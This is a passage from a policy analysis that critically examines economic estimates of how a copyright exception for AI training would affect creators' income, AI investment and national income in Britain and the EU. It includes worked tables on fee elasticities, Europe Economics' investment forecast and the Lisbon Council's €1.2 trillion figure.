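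People often quote these percentages in debates about exceptions, but they mostly reflect competition from AI. The study forecast losses under existing conditions, so its estimate is closer to a baseline than to the effect of changing the law. The loss due to an exception is the difference between outcomes with and without it when AI is present in both cases, as in the comparison Judge Chhabria called for. The figures below are invented, except for the total loss, which was chosen to match CISAC's 24%.

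| Songwriters' income (no AI = 100) | No AI | AI with licences | AI with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and royalties | 100 | 78 | 76 |
| Training fees | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **76** |

AI costs the songwriters 24 in the last column, but the exception accounts for only 4 of that. Half of the 4 is lost fees, and the other half is extra competition, assuming that free data makes AI music better or cheaper. In Luo and colleagues' model, however, the payments increase competition, so an exception might reduce it instead. If developers would have trained abroad without paying, the last two columns are the same and a domestic exception costs the songwriters nothing. British officials came close to this view in 2026, when they wrote that the effect of UK copyright law on how far frontier models replace human work was "highly uncertain" and could be particularly limited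 under the two exceptions.

In a release on licensing, BPI puts the British music industry's contribution at £8 billion in 2024 and says Goldman Sachs expects it to exceed £40 billion by 2035. That would require growth of about 16% a year for eleven years, compared with about 3.4% a year for Britain's creative industries as a whole between 2010 and 2024. The £8 billion and £40 billion figures probably measure different things. Neither the £40 billion forecast nor CISAC's €22 billion figure is usable as it stands in an assessment of an exception.

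### How much output depends on training fees

The last step is to turn lost fees into lost works. Economists use an elasticity, here the percentage by which output falls for each 1% of income that creators lose:

Fall in output = training fees as a share of income × share of those fees lost × elasticity

If training fees are 2% of creators' income, an exception removes all of them, and the elasticity of output with respect to income is 0.5, output falls by 2% × 1 × 0.5 = 1%. The table shows results for different fee shares and elasticities. In every case, the exception removes all the fees.

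| Training fees as a share of income | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 15% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 75% |

The last column corresponds to the ratio of three in PwC's Australian study. The first column is closer to recorded music after internet piracy, where output held up, though cheaper recording and distribution probably hid part of the response to lost income. The Canadian survey that Ernst & Young cited also suggests a low elasticity, since most creators said losing their royalties would not change their output, though it did not establish how much less the others would produce. An elasticity between 0.1 and 1 seems reasonable for most creators, but there is no good evidence for a single number within that range.

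The share of income is easier to check. Britain's creative industries outside software produced £84 billion of GVA in 2024. Training fees would equal 2% of that if British right holders earned about £1.7 billion a year from them, almost three times the newsletter's estimate for the whole world. If they earned £100 million, fees would be about 0.12% of that GVA. At an elasticity of 0.5, an exception that removed all of those fees would cut output by 0.06%, or £50 million. If fees grew tenfold, the loss would be £500 million. As with PwC's estimate, the loss to the whole economy would be smaller.

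The calculation's accuracy depends on whose income it uses, since publishers often keep the whole fee. For an author who does get a share and earns $20,000 a year from writing, a $2,500 payment spread over three years is about 4% of that income, twice the percentage in the example.

Some firms also rely on AI deals much more than the average firm does. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, the documentary company Curiosity Stream earned about a quarter of its revenue from them, while the homework service Chegg earned less than 5%. At an elasticity of 0.5, losing those deals would cut Curiosity Stream's output by about 12.5% and Chegg's by under 2.5%. An exception would cause losses of that size only if the buyers could lawfully get the same material without a contract, and a paywalled documentary archive is among the harder sources to replace.

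## Evidence on where AI is developed

An exception for AI training can bring a country new developers only if copyright is keeping them away. Economists have tested this by comparing countries with different laws, and officials have collected counts of AI models and surveys of start-ups that might leave. Consultants working for technology companies have forecast how much investment or national income a country would lose without an exception.

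### Do countries with looser copyright have more AI?

In its 2026 assessment, the UK government cited a finding that technology firms spend 5.25% more on research and development (R&D) in countries with fair use. It comes from Palmedo (2017), in *R&D Spending and Patenting in the Technology Hardware Sector*, which covers companies that make computers, phones, semiconductors and similar equipment. The data include at least 960 observations of firms for each year from 2000 to 2014. Palmedo counted seven countries as having fair use: the United States, Israel, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. In simplified form, the model is:

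ln(R&D) = β × F + controls + country effect + year effect

F is 1 if the firm's home country had fair use that year and 0 otherwise. The controls are the firm's sales, number of employees and home country's income per head. The country effect removes anything about a country that does not change over time, and the year effect removes changes that affect all countries at once. The 5.25% is the extra spending that β implies.

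American firms spend heavily on research and had fair use throughout the period, but the country effect controls for that difference. The estimate comes from countries that changed their law between 2000 and 2014, such as Singapore. When Palmedo left out American firms, about a quarter of the sample, the estimate rose to 6.16%.

This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of averages, but it is weak. Only a few countries changed their law, so anything else their governments did for the electronics industry in those years could have produced the same result. Palmedo did not report whether spending was growing faster in those countries before the law changed, the problem that undermined the study of private copying in Singapore. The data also list research under the country where a firm is based, so they cannot show that laboratories moved to countries with fair use.

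A second test counted American patents granted to non-American firms in similar industries from 2000 to 2012. Countries with fair use had more of these patents, but the result was significant only at the 90% level, a loose standard that chance alone would meet about one time in ten.

Palmedo also describes a study by the economist Josh Lerner of a 2008 American court ruling, which made it clearer that companies could store customers' television recordings remotely. Over the next two and a half years, American cloud computing firms attracted between $728 million and about $1.3 billion more venture capital than the trend among European firms implied. Because the ruling came at a known date, it is more plausible that the law caused the difference here than in comparisons of countries' general laws. However, American cloud companies might have pulled ahead of European ones anyway, and storing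 a customer's recordings is very different from training a model.

Only one of the cross-country studies measures AI innovation directly. *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Peukert, 2025) compares countries by their AI research papers, open-source projects, patents and new ventures. According to Peukert's article for the think tank CEPA, the study sorts countries into three groups. The permissive group includes the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Most EU countries are in the middle group, and most of South America is in the restrictive one. After adjusting for income, population and R&D investment, the study found that permissive countries produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month than restrictive ones.

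British officials cited this research when they assessed a broad exception for Britain. But Peukert already puts Britain in the permissive group, even though commercial developers there usually need a licence, so the study cannot predict what Britain would gain by joining that group. Moving Britain to another group would change the 38% figure, though the direction is not obvious.

Another problem with the patent figures is that the patents come from the US Patent Office, according to *The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026), a study for CCIA Europe and Google that reproduces Peukert's data. Firms tend to file at home first, which favours the group that contains the United States. Palmedo excluded American firms from the patent test for that reason.

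Causation may also run the other way, since a country with a large technology industry may adopt flexible copyright because its companies lobby for it. Peukert describes the result as a correlation and does not conclude that governments should let developers train for free. Peukert's later analysis for the European Parliament, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), recommends a statutory licence, similar to the compulsory licence proposed in India. It ranks an exception with opt-out last, because that option reduces the available data and does not fund new works.

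Researchers have been making similar comparisons for data mining since before the AI boom. Geib (2016), in *From infringement to exception*, argued that Europe lagged behind the United States and several Asian countries in data mining, partly because its copyright protection was relatively strong. Counts of research output differ on whether Europe lagged. In the European Commission's 2016 figures, the EU was ahead of North America in academic publications on data mining. According to the Lisbon Council's *Mapping Text and Data Mining* (2020), Americans produced almost half of all publications and patents in the field. Neither count measures how many projects researchers abandoned because of copyright.

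Other comparisons concern copyright exceptions more broadly. Palmedo (2017), in *The Impact of Copyright Exceptions for Researchers on Scholarly Output*, found that health and science researchers publish more papers and books in the years after their country adopts broader research exceptions. This timing supports a causal reading, but a government that broadens exceptions for researchers may also be increasing their funding. In a similarly correlational study, *The User Rights Database*, Flynn and Palmedo found higher revenue among software and other information firms in countries with more open rules, and no sign of harm to publishing or entertainment.

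### The investment gap with the United States

CCIA found that AI investment relative to the size of the economy was higher in countries with flexible copyright than in similarly developed countries with stricter rules. British officials reported the result and added that it "does not imply causation". The comparison includes the United States, which has far more venture capital than any other country and is home to most of the companies that train the largest models.

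CEPA's opinion article *Europe’s Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions* blames Europe's copyright rules for a widening gap with the United States. In 2024 American private investors put more than €101 billion into AI, about 73% of the world total, compared with €18 billion for Europe. That leaves about €19 billion for everywhere else, including China and also Japan and Singapore, which have broader exceptions than the EU. Singapore may still do well for its size, but if permissive law were the main reason for the American lead, Japan should have a visible share of the investment.

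Oxford Economics' *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026) compares seven economies in Asia and the Pacific. According to Douzenis's summary in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, Singapore has the most flexible rules and performs strongly in research, infrastructure and adoption. Australia has the least flexible rules and does well in infrastructure and adoption but only modestly in frontier research.

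Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of copyright from the effects of income, education or government spending. Douzenis accepts that many factors explain Australia's position and that Japan's favourable law cannot make up for every other weakness. The classification is also debatable. Palmedo counts Malaysia as one of seven fair use countries, but Douzenis places it among those where AI training faces more restrictive or uncertain rules.

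### Why so few models come from Britain

British officials reported that UK-based companies developed about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Officials also knew of no frontier model trained in a British data centre.

The fall to zero probably exaggerates the decline. In the same assessment, officials named Google DeepMind as a UK-based firm that has produced frontier models, though it trained them abroad. The count may assign DeepMind's models to its American parent, Google, which bought the London company in 2014. If so, part of the decline reflects a change of ownership rather than a change in where the engineers work. A country's share can also fall while its number of models rises, because companies worldwide now release many more models.

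Britain's rules on commercial training hardly changed over those fifteen years, so copyright can explain the decline only if something made those rules matter more. They may matter more now because developers train on billions of web pages, and Japan and the EU have loosened their laws. But over the same period developers also began to need far more computing power and electricity. Officials said the copyright regime was likely to be a barrier to training frontier models, and listed computing capacity and energy costs as other possible causes of the decline.

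According to the government's assessment, about one in three British AI start-ups told Tech Nation, a network for technology companies, that they were considering relocating. More than 25% gave better funding or access to a larger market as a main reason, while just over 10% cited the regulatory environment. If those percentages refer only to the firms considering a move, about 3% of all start-ups cited regulation. Even if they refer to all start-ups, copyright is only one part of regulation. The survey also does not show how many firms left.

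A developer that trains in Britain gains an advantage, A, such as being near its staff or customers. It pays extra for computing and energy, E, and extra for copyright licences or legal risk, L. It trains in Britain if:

A > E + L

An exception reduces L to zero, so it changes the decision only when A is greater than E but less than E + L. Suppose A is £10 million, E is £30 million and L is £15 million for one training run. The developer goes abroad with or without an exception. If cheaper electricity and new data centres cut E to £5 million, the developer would still go abroad under the present law but would stay with an exception. Copyright could therefore matter very little until Britain solves its energy problem and a great deal afterwards, and a survey taken now would not detect that later effect.

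Developers that cannot move provide better evidence of the burden copyright imposes than those that can. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) documents the difficulties public and open-source developers report in acquiring data, complying with opt-outs and working within licence terms. A public research institute cannot easily shift its training to California, so it may respond to strict rules by changing what it builds. Counts of relocated firms would not capture this effect.

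### The forecast of lost British investment

CCIA commissioned the most detailed British forecast, Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025). The report concluded that Britain could lose between 17% and 38% of its AI investment for 2025 without an exception.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI investment in 2025 | Press figure | $320 billion |
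| Part sensitive to a mining exception | 67.5%, from a survey | $216 billion |
| Britain's part with an exception | 2% share continues | $4.3 billion |
| Britain's part without one, high case | Stays at the 2024 level | $3.2 billion |
| Britain's part without one, low case | Falls by 40%, from the same survey | $1.9 billion |
| Loss | 4.3 − 3.2 to 4.3 − 1.9 | $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion |

The percentages do not depend on the size of Britain's AI sector. Algebraically, the 2% cancels out, which leaves:

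Share of AI investment lost = s × (1 − k ÷ (1 + g))

Here s is the share of investment that depends on mining, k is this year's level of that investment in Britain as a fraction of last year's, and g is worldwide growth. Europe Economics used 0.675 for s and 36% for g. The table keeps those values and changes only the assumption about what happens in Britain without an exception.

| Mining-dependent investment in Britain | Share of all British AI investment lost |
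|---|---|
| Falls by 40% | 38% |
| Stays flat | 18% (17% in the study, after rounding) |
| Grows at half the world rate | 9% |
| Grows at the world rate | 0% |

Europe Economics considered only the first two rows. It justifies them by arguing that companies had been investing expecting Britain to adopt an exception eventually, so a refusal would deter them. However, the British AI sector's output more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 without an exception, so an abrupt stop to growth is an extreme assumption for the optimistic case.

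The survey behind s and the 40% fall, by the polling firm JL Partners, asked 500 developers, investors and others in British AI to estimate what would happen across the whole sector. Few of them could know this, and many would benefit from an exception. Before asking about leaving Britain, the pollsters told them that firms without legal protection would risk infringement if they trained on public data. On average, respondents thought that about 60% of the work would stay. The study was cautious in one respect, because Europe Economics applied the 40% fall only to investment that depends on mining, although respondents had answered for all AI investment.

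The 36% growth rate is calculated from a 2021 figure from Stanford University's AI Index and a 2025 figure from the Financial Times, and the two figures may not cover the same spending. They imply $235 billion for 2024, while the OECD venture capital data in the same study add up to $123 billion.

Europe Economics added $271 million for investment outside AI, mostly in scientific research. Britain already has an exception for non-commercial researchers, so this addition is especially uncertain.

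Publishers hired the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to criticise this forecast and two others, by Public First and the Centre for British Progress. The consultancy argued, among other things, that the forecasts ignored obstacles other than copyright. In CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), Matthew Sinclair replied that present investment already reflects such obstacles as energy prices. It does, but those obstacles also affect how much investment would change under a new law, and a survey about copyright alone cannot measure that effect. Sinclair conceded that the Centre for British Progress study assumes other constraints are removed, which makes its result closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

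Britain's decision in March 2026 to drop its planned exception allows a partial test of Europe Economics' analysis. If the analysis was right, investment that depends on text and data mining should stagnate or fall in Britain from 2026 while it grows elsewhere. The test is only partial because Britain did not permanently rule out an exception, so companies may still expect one.

### The Lisbon Council's €1.2 trillion

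In a Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council, Biga compares three copyright regimes for the European Union and estimates that much larger sums depend on the choice between them.

| Rule for training | Extra GDP by 2035 compared with a licence for every work |
|---|---|
| Licence for every work (opt-in) | 0, the baseline |
| Exception with opt-out (present law) | €942 billion |
| Exception without opt-out | €1.2 trillion |

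The middle figure is what remains after opt-outs remove part of the full gain:

Gain with opt-out = G × (1 − h)

The gain, G, is €1.2 trillion, and h, the share lost when owners withdraw their works, is about 21.5%. The loss is therefore €258 billion, which Biga calls the price of keeping creators' right to opt out. The EU already has an exception with opt-out, so the remaining €942 billion is what it would give up by requiring a licence for every work. Only the €258 billion would come from loosening the law.

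The result depends mostly on G, especially on how much of AI's benefit disappears when European copyright becomes stricter. Thelle and colleagues also arrive at €1.2 trillion, but as the yearly gain, about 8% of GDP, once generative AI is widely used in the EU under today's opt-out law. If Biga's figure is also yearly, almost all of AI's benefit to Europe would depend on the rules for training. If it is a total for about ten years, the average is €120 billion a year, which is still a large effect for one area of law.

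European firms, like British and Australian firms, can use models trained abroad. They would lose that benefit only if developers withheld the models or the EU applied its own licensing rules to them. The table shows how Biga's results change if only part of G depends on European training rules.

| Part of G that depends on training rules | Cost of requiring licences | Cost of the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
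| All | €942 billion | €258 billion |
| A quarter | €236 billion | €65 billion |
| 12% | €113 billion | €31 billion |
| 1% | €9 billion | €3 billion |

The 12% row comes from Thelle and colleagues, who attribute €200 billion of a possible €1.65 trillion a year to producing AI in Europe. The rest comes from using AI in ordinary work or in research. The 12% share shows how far the total falls if the law affects only European developers. It doesn't measure the part that depends on copyright, because some production would continue under strict rules, and those rules might also harm some use.

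Biga also warns that technology firms can easily move to countries with looser rules. The text presents this as a risk, but a highlighted quotation beside it states that strict limits "will trigger" relocation. The country comparisons do not support that degree of certainty. Biga also argues that European developers have planned their training around the present rules, so a new licensing duty could make those investments less valuable, and that years of negotiation over the law would leave firms unsure what to build. This argument does not depend on the trillion-euro figure.

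Thelle and colleagues forecast the cost of restricting the EU's present exception at €600 billion a year.

| Source of the loss | € billion a year |
|---|---|
| Less powerful AI | 275 |
| One-year delay in adopting AI | 175 |
| Less productive research | 90 |
| Less AI development in Europe | 60 |

Only the last row, a tenth of the total, is about where companies develop AI. The largest row draws on a test in which a model trained without mined data scored 0.25 on complex reasoning, against 0.51 for one trained with it. The test shows that the data are valuable, but a change in the EU's rules on copying in Europe would not make an American developer discard its web data. As with Biga's estimate, the loss would occur only if developers offered Europeans a weaker model or none at all.

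The €1.2 trillion is also a gross figure, because it includes growth that other technologies would have brought anyway. Thelle and colleagues estimate that generative AI would raise productivity by an average of 0.8% a year, but by only about 0.35% after subtracting that growth. If the €1.2 trillion is reduced in the same proportion, the yearly gain would be about €525 billion.

### Which location matters for national income

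A company can design a model in one country, train it in a second and sell it in a third. A British copyright exception would affect each activity differently.

| Activity in Britain | Size | Likely effect of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | None known | Removes one barrier, leaves energy and computing costs |
| Designing frontier models | About £2 billion of GVA in 2024 | Small, because the copying takes place abroad |
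| Fine-tuning, narrow models and applications | Part of a wider AI sector worth about £8 billion of GVA in 2024 | Possible gain for firms that need unlicensed works |
| Using AI | Possibly £55 billion to £140 billion of extra GVA in 2030 | Small, because foreign models are already available |

AI affects national income mostly through its use. In the analysis for the European Parliament, Peukert cites recent estimates that the benefit to users is about ten times the AI industry's revenue. But a domestic exception probably has little effect on use, as the British adoption figures suggest. Its direct effects are small and fall mainly on fine-tuning and specialised tools, where firms may be unable to move their copying abroad. Better evidence on those firms would help officials more than another count of frontier models.

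Training itself adds less to national income than the amount invested. If an exception brought a £500 million training centre to Britain and £350 million of that paid for imported chips, £150 million would go to British builders, electricity suppliers and engineers. Most of them would otherwise have done other work. If they produced 10% more value at the centre than in that work, the country would gain £15 million, plus any tax on the centre's later profits. A foreign owner would take the remaining profits abroad. Companies with headquarters outside Britain already earn 52% of the British AI sector's revenue.

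Some argue that training brings the better-paid work with it. In a briefing on how to assess an exception, CCIA says that it makes sense to fine-tune models near where companies train them, and that other firms benefit from the skills and equipment that AI investment leaves behind. DeepMind is a counterexample, since its British engineers develop models that Google trains elsewhere. It is only one company, but it shows that a country can keep skilled jobs when the training happens abroad.

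Local training could also produce models that better suit local needs, including in smaller languages. However, Peukert notes that companies outside Europe develop most AI, and argues that a statutory licence would keep European works in their training data. Danish or Welsh speakers are affected more by whether developers can use texts in their language than by which country the developers train in.
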